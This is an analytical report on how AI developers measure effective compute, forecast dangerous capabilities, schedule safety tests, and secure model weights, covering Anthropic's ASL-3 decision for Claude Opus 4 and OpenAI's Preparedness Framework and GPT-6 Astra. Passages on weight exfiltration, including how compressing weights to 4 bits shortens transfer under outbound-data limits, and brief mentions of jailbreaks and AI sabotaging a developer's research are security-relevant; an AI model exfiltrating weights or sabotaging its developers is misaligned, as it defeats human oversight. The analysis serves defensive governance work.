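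Epoch AI expected the mismatch between training compute and capability to shrink, because post-training could not keep growing so much faster than the rest of the compute budget for much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, scaling it further noticeably raises the total, and the total becomes a better guide to capability again. This is a fair reason not to generalize too much from GPT-5. But the next improvement that needs little compute may come from somewhere other than post-training, and a developer is unlikely to know how much it helps before trying it.

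### Measuring effective compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores do reflect reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. The difficulty is that each benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and chose the values that best fit this formula:

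score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The conversion from capability to computation comes from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data, and capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Effective compute therefore rises between two models by a factor of e^(difference in capability / 0.168).

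GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this capability scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 with its reasoning set to high. The difference of 0.56 corresponds to a 28-fold rise in effective compute, or more than two fourfold intervals, even though GPT-5 probably took fewer operations to train. The three Llama families give different conversion rates (0.12, 0.18 and 0.20), which put the rise anywhere from 16-fold to 106-fold. Any rise in that range would have required a test. Some of the gain comes from run-time reasoning, so the 28-fold figure overstates how much the training alone had improved.

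The method is less convincing when the gap is small. Epoch AI uses a similar conversion to estimate training compute for models whose developers don't disclose it. When it tested its conversion on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. If an estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, a true fourfold rise would look like a 1.8-fold rise. Epoch AI doesn't apply its conversion to reasoning models, because the relationship between training and scores may be different for them.

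Estimating GPT-4.5's training compute from its benchmark scores gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while estimating it from hardware figures gives 2 to 9 times as many. The difference may be more than measurement error, because GPT-4.5 seems to have gained less from its training compute than would be expected for its size. An outsider with only the benchmark scores would have estimated three times GPT-4's total, which is below a fourfold trigger, while OpenAI's own records probably showed a total well above that trigger.

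A single overall score can also hide a specialised skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves interpreting images. A model whose developer concentrates on programming may improve at hacking much faster than its average score suggests. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks would do better with a scale built only from programming and security tests, though fewer scores would be available to fit it.

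Benchmark scores also become useful later than loss does. Engineers can track loss continuously during pretraining, but a raw checkpoint scores lower on benchmarks than its weights could after further training, as the Llama 3 and OLMo evidence showed. Benchmarks are therefore least reliable during the run, even though they reflect the new methods better than loss, which misses much of what reinforcement learning adds.

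### How quickly methods improve

Between training runs, a developer could try to schedule tests from the average rate of progress. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year and the developer keeps its hardware constant, effective compute grows fourfold in

12 × log 4 / log *g* months.

Estimates of *g* have risen considerably. The standard older estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and others, is about 3, based on pretraining methods from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is about 6, with a range of 1 to 50 depending mostly on which Llama family they used for the conversion. It rises to 9 if they track the models that got the most capability from their compute instead of the most capable models.

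*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives much higher estimates. For each of many capability levels, the author identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute to date, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold improvement per year, and an average using the author's subjective weights was 60-fold.

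| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a 4× rise | Time for a 6× rise | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 (pretraining only) | 3× | 15 months | 20 months | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 9 months | 12 months | 2.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 8 months | 10 months | 3× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 6 months | 8 months | 4× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 4 months | 5 months | 7.7× |

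The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure covers post-training, while the older one doesn't. It also measures how little compute someone needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached. A company that is catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, which the leading company can't do. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained heavily on another model's outputs, so their 6 to 9 is probably a better guess for a leading developer. I would not put much weight on any of these numbers, since the MIRI author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At the ends of that range, a fourfold rise takes either two years or three months.

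An average also hides sudden jumps in progress. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. In simulations, their method took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. A developer could therefore finish a training run before a change was detectable in the trend.

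### Forecasting a particular ability

Developers want to know when a model will be able to do a specific dangerous thing, and effective compute is only a proxy for that. Several studies have tried to predict specific abilities directly, though they used ordinary benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues studied 77 public models from 21 families and found that three underlying abilities explained about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard tests. They then fitted curves from those abilities to harder tasks, using the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. The curves predicted well even on tasks where earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps that seemed unpredictable. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, because model families differ so much in efficiency. The team published its curves in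 May 2024, and the predictions held up that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

These forecasts are based on the new model's scores on easier tests, so a developer can't make them before the model exists. They could still shorten the evaluation gap. If a few hours of automated tests on a checkpoint can predict the result of a month-long evaluation, the developer can start that evaluation, or stop training, much sooner.

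Other studies predict performance from training compute alone. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to set a sixfold buffer, because the tested range just covers it.

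A 3-point error can still correspond to a twofold difference in computation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the value Ho and colleagues give their reference test, a fourfold rise in computation lifts a score of 50% to only about 56%. On a steeper benchmark, the same error would correspond to a smaller difference in computation. The largest models in the study used about a thousandth of Llama 3's computation, so the result may not hold for the models that need protecting.

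*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) made longer-range forecasts of how often models solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate, so the prediction for a true success rate of 1% would fall between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%. That would be accurate enough for many safety decisions, but forecasts of success within 10,000 attempts were much less accurate, and a determined attacker might well make that many.

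Lourie, Hu and Cho reached a gloomier conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores moved up and down, showed no trend, stayed flat and then shot up, or fell as models improved. Small changes to a test could matter too. One common-sense quiz gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

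The results conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 study with the 3-point error left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, because they made the fit worse. Once a model can do a task some of the time, more computation usually improves its score predictably, provided the developer keeps its methods the same. Before that point, forecasters have little to extrapolate from. Multiple-choice scoring makes this worse, because a model may steadily assign more probability to the right answer but score no higher until that answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for substitute measures that would give earlier warning, and tries to predict accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints no later than step 80,000. In a 90-day run at constant speed, that would mean forecasting the final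 result on day 5.

For dangerous abilities, forecasts matter most before a model's first successes, because evaluators want warning before it can carry out an attack. But the forecasts become reliable only after the model has started to succeed at something similar. Evaluators can partly get around this by testing the steps of an attack separately, since a model will manage some steps earlier than others.

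Post-training adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what performance developers can realistically attain after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. It notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions. For security, the attainable score is more useful to predict than the average, because a capable thief would try to get the most out of the weights. But the attainable score rises whenever someone finds a better post-training method.

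### Can a developer set the buffer in advance?

A fourfold or sixfold buffer is feasible when a developer scales up a known method and tests for an ability its smaller models already partly show. The developer could train a series of models, plot their scores and estimate how much more compute it would take to reach a dangerous score. Experts would still have to decide which score counts as dangerous.

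Even then, the developer has to allow for measurement error. If its estimate of effective compute is too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch AI's check, a measured fourfold rise is really an 8.8-fold rise, which exceeds a sixfold buffer before testing starts. To stay inside the buffer, even with instant results, the developer would have to test at every measured 2.7-fold rise. Developers know their own operation counts and can probably measure more accurately than outsiders, but Anthropic still couldn't establish its sixfold buffer with that information, and Google DeepMind stopped publishing a multiple.

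Nobody can establish the buffer in advance when the training method changes. When reasoning training first appeared, it improved models roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, enough to use up a sixfold buffer with almost no extra compute. A developer that introduces a method like that has to test the model again, even if training compute has barely increased, and it doesn't know how much of the buffer is left until the results arrive.

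## Claude Opus 4: stronger security before the tests were conclusive

A developer that can't tell how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability still has to decide how well to guard it. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced tighter protection for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard because it couldn't show that the model was safe with less, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

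### Preparing on the strength of a forecast

The threshold, CBRN-3, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold to stay at ASL-2. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic thought later models would soon be near or past the threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

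Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were required. It also wanted to start early because it expected the first version to have faults that it would have to find and fix in use. So it decided to prepare based on an older model's scores and a guess about the trend, before it had final results for Opus 4.

A developer has to act on forecasts like this when its security improvements take a long time. Anthropic put ASL-3 security into force 20 months after first promising it. That is only a rough guide to how long one step up in security takes, because Anthropic had some of the measures early on and might have moved faster in an emergency. But if the company had waited for Opus 4's results and then needed even half that time, it would have had to spend ten months either with weak protection or without its best model.

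### Which versions Anthropic tested

Anthropic tested Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, throughout their training. It tested several snapshots of each with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. It generally ran every test on every snapshot, and where possible let the model answer both quickly and after long reasoning.

Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or independent work. Anthropic therefore gave its leaders the scores of every snapshot, not just the version it meant to release. This is the right way to assess the risk of theft, because a thief can take any snapshot. One that the company rejected for writing worse code might be the best at biology, and would then need at least as much protection as the released model.

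Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. It also used tools more effectively, and its behaviour in sessions with experts was more concerning. Several outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Sonnet 4 improved less, so Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The company also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

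Anthropic's account of this process gives no dates for the individual snapshots, but the training data included public web pages as of March 2025, so training continued at least into that month. Anthropic then had less than three months to finish the model, test the release candidates and decide how to protect them.

That wasn't long enough to settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model, and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it found that the model had not crossed it. It also observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. The evaluation gap is therefore longest for the models most likely to need protection.

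### Security while the model was still in training

Anthropic said that it was activating ASL-3 "as part of launching Claude Opus 4", and gave no earlier date for meeting the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the launch, still described ASL-2 as appropriate for all the company's current models. Opus 4's weights almost certainly existed by then, because outside experts had to test the model before release. Anthropic may have meant only released models, or it may have kept the wording from an earlier version.

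Some of the ASL-3 measures were older than the launch. One was a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic discussed this control in July 2023, and in May 2025 it wrote of its "continued use" of it. In October 2024 it said many of the planned measures were already in place, but in May 2025 it still called its limits on outgoing data preliminary.

Anthropic therefore probably trained Opus 4 under ASL-2 security plus whichever ASL-3 measures were ready. This would have been better than ASL-2 alone, but there is no public evidence that the full ASL-3 standard protected the checkpoints before launch. Anthropic's early decision gave the released model stronger security from launch, which is less protection than securing it from the start of training.

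### Reversing the burden of proof

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required staff who wanted to keep a model at ASL-2 to show that it was unlikely to reach a threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. If they couldn't, the company acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under a conventional safety rule, a developer raises its security only when a test shows that a model is dangerous, so an inconclusive test leaves security unchanged.

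To justify staying at ASL-2, staff had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm, and show in tests that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that the low scores reflected the model's abilities and not badly designed tests. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy then decided whether the case was good enough.

A simple calculation shows why this default makes sense. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let *H* be the expected harm that stronger security would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the security. Raising security is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, or

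*p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm is 50 times the cost, the developer should act whenever *p* exceeds 2%. A rule that requires proof of danger would leave the model under weaker security until *p* was far higher. The reversed rule comes closer to the right threshold, though version 2.2 doesn't specify how low *p* must be for weaker security to be acceptable.

Preparing early also lowers *C*. Anthropic had already paid for most of the ASL-3 measures by the time it had to decide whether to apply them to Opus 4, so applying them unnecessarily would waste relatively little. A developer that had built nothing would have faced a long delay, giving it a strong incentive to interpret the tests as reassuring.

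Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the upgrade as a cautious step that the policy allowed. But it also says that the policy requires a higher standard when the company has not determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. The first description applies to building the protections, which Anthropic chose to do early. The second applies to using them, which Anthropic had to do once its tests of Opus 4 failed to rule out the danger.

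The rule still left a gap during training, because it required stronger security only after staff had finished a full assessment and failed to show that the model was safe. An untested checkpoint kept its existing protection, even though nobody could yet show that it was safe either. A consistent rule would apply the stronger security to every checkpoint of a run that might cross a threshold, and lower it only when the tests justified doing so. This is close to the security by default that RAND suggested for unassessed models.

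The reversed burden of proof also causes false alarms. Anthropic expected there might be "a substantial period" in which it couldn't rule out a danger even though a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. In that period a company may pay for security that a model doesn't need. This is acceptable when the next level of security is nearly finished, as it was in 2025. When the next level is years away, the same rule effectively commits the company to stop developing more capable models whenever the tests are unclear.

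### Two people for every request

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. For example, staff computers run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews. The company had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security or related roles, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2%. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

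Protecting the weights matters partly because someone who stole only the weights would have Claude without some of its new safeguards. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to check Claude's inputs and outputs and stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. In one set of tests, Anthropic found that its ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer to questions about biology.

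An employee who needs access to the weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone, and security staff can check the record of requests. The control is weaker if colleagues approve requests out of habit, or if an employee with a plausible reason for access misuses that access.

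### Why slower transfers protect a large file

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Such a limit can delay a thief for weeks while ordinary users barely notice it, because weights are far larger than most things that employees and customers need to send. An answer of a thousand tokens is about 5 KB of text, so copying Llama 3's 810 GB of weights means sending as much data as 160 million such answers.

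The table shows how long it would take to copy 810 GB at different speeds. The last column assumes defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day it continues, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability 0.95^*T*.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 810 GB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | almost 100% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | over 99% |
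| 100 megabits per second | 18 hours | 96% |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.5 days | 68% |
| 1 megabit per second | 75 days | 2% |

The first reductions in the limits on outbound data hardly help, because a thief can still copy the weights within a day. Most of the benefit comes when copying takes longer than the defenders usually need to notice it. Anthropic had not reached that point in May 2025, but it expected its limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. Until then, setting the limits helped mainly by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

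A thief can shrink the file first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model only slightly worse, and it cuts the transfer time from 75 days to 19. With the same daily risk of detection, the thief's chance of success rises from 2% to 38%. Developers therefore have to base the limit on the smallest useful copy. They also have to guard against someone carrying the weights out on a disk, which a network limit can't prevent. The limit doesn't protect small secrets either, since a thief could send out a 5 MB document describing a training method in 40 seconds at 1 megabit per second.

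In principle, limits on outgoing data suit training better than serving customers. A training cluster doesn't have to send answers to customers, so the developer can set its limit very low. But engineers regularly have legitimate reasons to move whole checkpoints, for example to another data centre for testing, and each route needs its own protection because an attacker could use it. Anthropic regards its limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thinks may eventually be necessary.

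### The employees the standard leaves out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state.

"Sophisticated" here means anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. The standard still covers other employees, but not a disgruntled but otherwise ordinary engineer whose job involves the weights. RAND's SL3, which ASL-3 had closely resembled, does cover disgruntled employees.

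Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its list of past changes. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards. It also argued that few employees could steal the model, so those employees didn't change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

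Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks are more likely than theft, since anyone with an account can try one. But the company can fix a jailbreak, and aimed to do so within days or weeks, whereas it can't fix a stolen copy of the model. If one employee published the weights, large numbers of people would permanently have a version without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. In the activation report, the company warned that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that its most serious scenarios require.

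The small number of employees with access is not very reassuring either, because a single employee could steal the weights. If 200 people could obtain them and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them, the company would face a risk of about 2% per year. Anthropic has not published the number of people with access, so the actual risk could be much lower or higher. The argument about AI research is stronger, although it leaves unclear why version 2.2 required ASL-3 security for that threshold at all.

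The timing is also open to criticism, because outsiders learn less from a company's claim of compliance if it can narrow the standard a week before it has to meet it. Anthropic didn't say whether it would have met the old version. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from around the launch, points out that such policies are voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. So nobody outside the company could have required it to keep the old wording.

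The change probably affected Anthropic's obligations more than its security. Requiring a second person's approval obstructs an insider acting alone, including one the standard no longer covers. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, but it no longer had to show that this protection was good enough.

### How version 3 changed the rule

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. So that it didn't have to rely on those judgements alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. That threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company already had. The next thresholds would have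 required ASL-4, which version 2.2 had not set out in detail.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, because if the careful ones pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that theft of their weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That keeps the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it unconditionally.

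The fourfold trigger and the six-month limit on post-training improvements are both gone, and no interval in effective compute has replaced them, even in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. That version mentions a multiple only in a footnote explaining what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. In the footnote's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold per year, and would grow 81-fold if progress doubled in speed.

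Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to rise fourfold, so on average a report would arrive before the old fourfold trigger applied. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise ninefold in six months. A single training run can also cause a large jump between two reports at any rate of progress. Under version 3.4, a report can leave out anything that happened in the 30 days before its publication.

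Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those earlier ones. This deadline doesn't limit how long staff may use a model before Anthropic makes that determination. Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after opening the model to widespread staff use, which would meet a 30-day deadline only if it made the determination at least 12 days after that use began.

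The reporting rules for unreleased models have also become narrower. Version 3.0 applied to any of the dangers on Anthropic's list, including biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires coverage only if a model could pose greater risks from pursuing harmful goals of its own or from automating research. This makes sense for internal use, because employees are unlikely to build a biological weapon with the model, but less sense for theft, because a stolen model with new biology capabilities is just as dangerous if it was never released. The rules also don't cover checkpoints that staff have not yet started to use for their work.

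In version 3.4, Anthropic makes no specific promise about the security of models in training. It also drops version 2.2's requirement to stop training any model that matched one still waiting for ASL-3 security. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people who have basic training make biological or chemical weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new ones, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. In 2025, Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4 for a similar ability.

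Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Neither promise specifies how its security team should protect an untested checkpoint.

In practice, the next model probably starts with better protection than Opus 4 had, because Anthropic's controls, like Google's, carry over from one model to the next. If Anthropic keeps all new checkpoints in the environment these controls cover, those checkpoints will have ASL-3 security from the first day of training. Anthropic could promise this with little extra effort, and outsiders could hold it to the promise.

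## OpenAI: from testing at every doubling to restricting GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began with a shorter testing interval than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also treated a forecast of danger as a reason to strengthen security, so that this slow work could start before the dangerous model existed. OpenAI dropped the interval in April 2025. In August 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already trained, might be at the company's highest risk level, and it tightened security around the model over the following weeks.

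### The rule of December 2023

The beta framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each kind, OpenAI planned to rate a model as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It promised to release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if those ratings were high or lower.

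The security a model needed depended on its score without safeguards. This is the right score for judging the risk from theft, because safeguards do little to constrain someone who has stolen the model. To find it, evaluators had to test the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for a specific kind of misuse.

OpenAI promised to run these tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change in ability. A more than twofold increase in effective compute would trigger them, as would a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The breakthrough trigger could have applied to the reasoning methods behind GPT-5, whose effect a count of operations would not have reflected. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise those methods as a breakthrough before tests had shown how much they helped.

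### What a shorter interval gains

OpenAI stated no buffer in effective compute, so outsiders couldn't check whether a twofold interval was short enough. The condition for avoiding overshoot does show how large the buffer had to be. If a run matches the effective compute of the last safely tested model on day *t₀* and each test lasts *τ* days, an interval of *I* needs a buffer of at least

*I* + *τ*/*t₀*

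In the 90-day run that ends at 16 times its predecessor's effective compute, *t₀* is 5.6 days. If a test takes one day, a twofold interval needs a buffer of 2.2 and a fourfold interval needs 4.2. If a test takes 30 days, they need 7.3 and 9.3. Halving the interval nearly halves the buffer when tests take one day, but reduces it by only about a fifth when they take 30 days.

The doubling rule would also require tests on days 11, 22.5, 45 and 90 of that run. With month-long tests, the second would start before the first ended, and the third before the second ended. OpenAI could make the rule practical by automating most of the tests or by pausing training during each one. Pausing would cut the necessary buffer to 2.

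*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to prefer the shorter interval anyway. It cites research in which in-context learning, picking up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might therefore appear over a threefold increase or less, and a developer testing at every fourfold increase could miss it. This is an analogy from a single, harmless ability, but it shows that useful abilities can appear over a fairly small increase in compute. The assessment adds that OpenAI's rule would be wiser only if the company could keep to it.

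### Forecasts as a reason to act

OpenAI recognised in 2023 that hardening security takes time. It planned to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale so it could forecast them and prepare. The team responsible for the framework would report monthly to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group.

If a model's risk without safeguards reached the high level, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company promised to harden its security by the time the model reached that level. It might restrict the weights to a short list of named people, require strict approval for access, and run the model only in controlled environments. OpenAI's rule was better on this point than Anthropic's, which used forecasts only for information. For protecting weights, this difference mattered more than whether the testing interval was twofold or fourfold.

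Tests at every doubling could not have given enough warning by themselves. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual growth, effective compute doubles in a little under four months, while Anthropic needed 20 months to put its ASL-3 security into force. OpenAI therefore had to forecast several doublings ahead, where forecasts are least reliable for abilities that models have barely begun to show. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi considered this the biggest danger in the approach, because OpenAI might fail to anticipate a sudden jump when warning mattered most.

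The framework includes an example that resembles what happened with Astra. In the example, OpenAI's staff find a better way to prompt models and revise their forecasts. They now expect the next model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity when it finishes training, which gives the company six months' warning. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below, and secures the weights against every attacker who would now want them.

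Some readers thought the risk levels were set too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, withdrew most of an earlier favourable judgement for this reason and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower them. In cybersecurity, a model could reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, but it could do a great deal of damage well before then.

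### What is known of compliance

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company published its test results when it released GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Those results don't show whether OpenAI also tested at each doubling during training. Outsiders can't work out when those tests were due because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute.

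GPT-4.5 shows how many tests this could involve. Epoch AI's hardware estimates put its training compute at 6 to 27 times that of GPT-4, or two to four complete doublings before allowing for better methods. OpenAI released other models in between, so some of those doublings may have occurred outside the GPT-4.5 run.

### Version 2 replaces the interval with judgement

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, no longer sets a compute interval for testing. Its change log lists 12 changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but doesn't mention the interval. OpenAI said it wanted more automated tests because advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weaker reason to drop the interval altogether, since the beta version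 already had a separate trigger for new methods.

Version 2 focuses on deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents used only by staff if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. For a model still in training, OpenAI promises to test a suitable checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, OpenAI may therefore skip the test that would have corrected it. The old testing interval had its faults, but it required a test regardless of the expected result.

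The tests come in two kinds. Automated "scalable evaluations" use scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" then check those results using experts, outside testers or laboratory studies. Automating the first stage should shorten the evaluation gap considerably.

Evaluators try to match what an attacker could get out of the version that OpenAI intends to deploy, which may be less than a thief could get out of stolen weights. The framework suggests fine-tuning a model for the tests if, for example, OpenAI plans to release the weights. But a thief can fine-tune them whatever OpenAI's release plans are, so tests without fine-tuning would underestimate what a stolen copy could do.

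OpenAI also reduced the four levels to two. A model at the High level must have security that meets OpenAI's High standard during development, and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level must have both safeguards and stronger security during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Version 2 also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity from being able to exploit unknown flaws in all software to being able to exploit them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

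The High security standard includes encryption, separated networks, strong login checks, access limited by job role, and staff on call at all hours. It says access to models "may require additional approvals", which is less definite than Anthropic's rule that two people must approve each request. OpenAI refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 rather than RAND's levels, so it is hard to tell which attackers the High standard is meant to stop.

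OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models. Version 2 tells staff to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified one, and says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This promise kept part of the beta version's idea of acting on forecasts.

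ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and more sensibly organised. But the post complained that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to weight security, where the list of measures is long but there is no target for how likely theft may be. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for European and Californian law in May 2026, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

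### The signals about Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on an assessment by experts and on internal tests over "the past few days" that had shown large advances in programming and hacking.

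The six months between February and August give a rough idea of how much warning the High level provides. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in that time. With a threefold buffer, testing at every doubling leaves a factor of 1.5 for the time the tests take, and testing at every fourfold increase is too infrequent. This estimate rests on one case and an assumed growth rate, and the February model may not have been exactly at the High threshold, so the true buffer could be quite different.

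OpenAI spent most of August gathering more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

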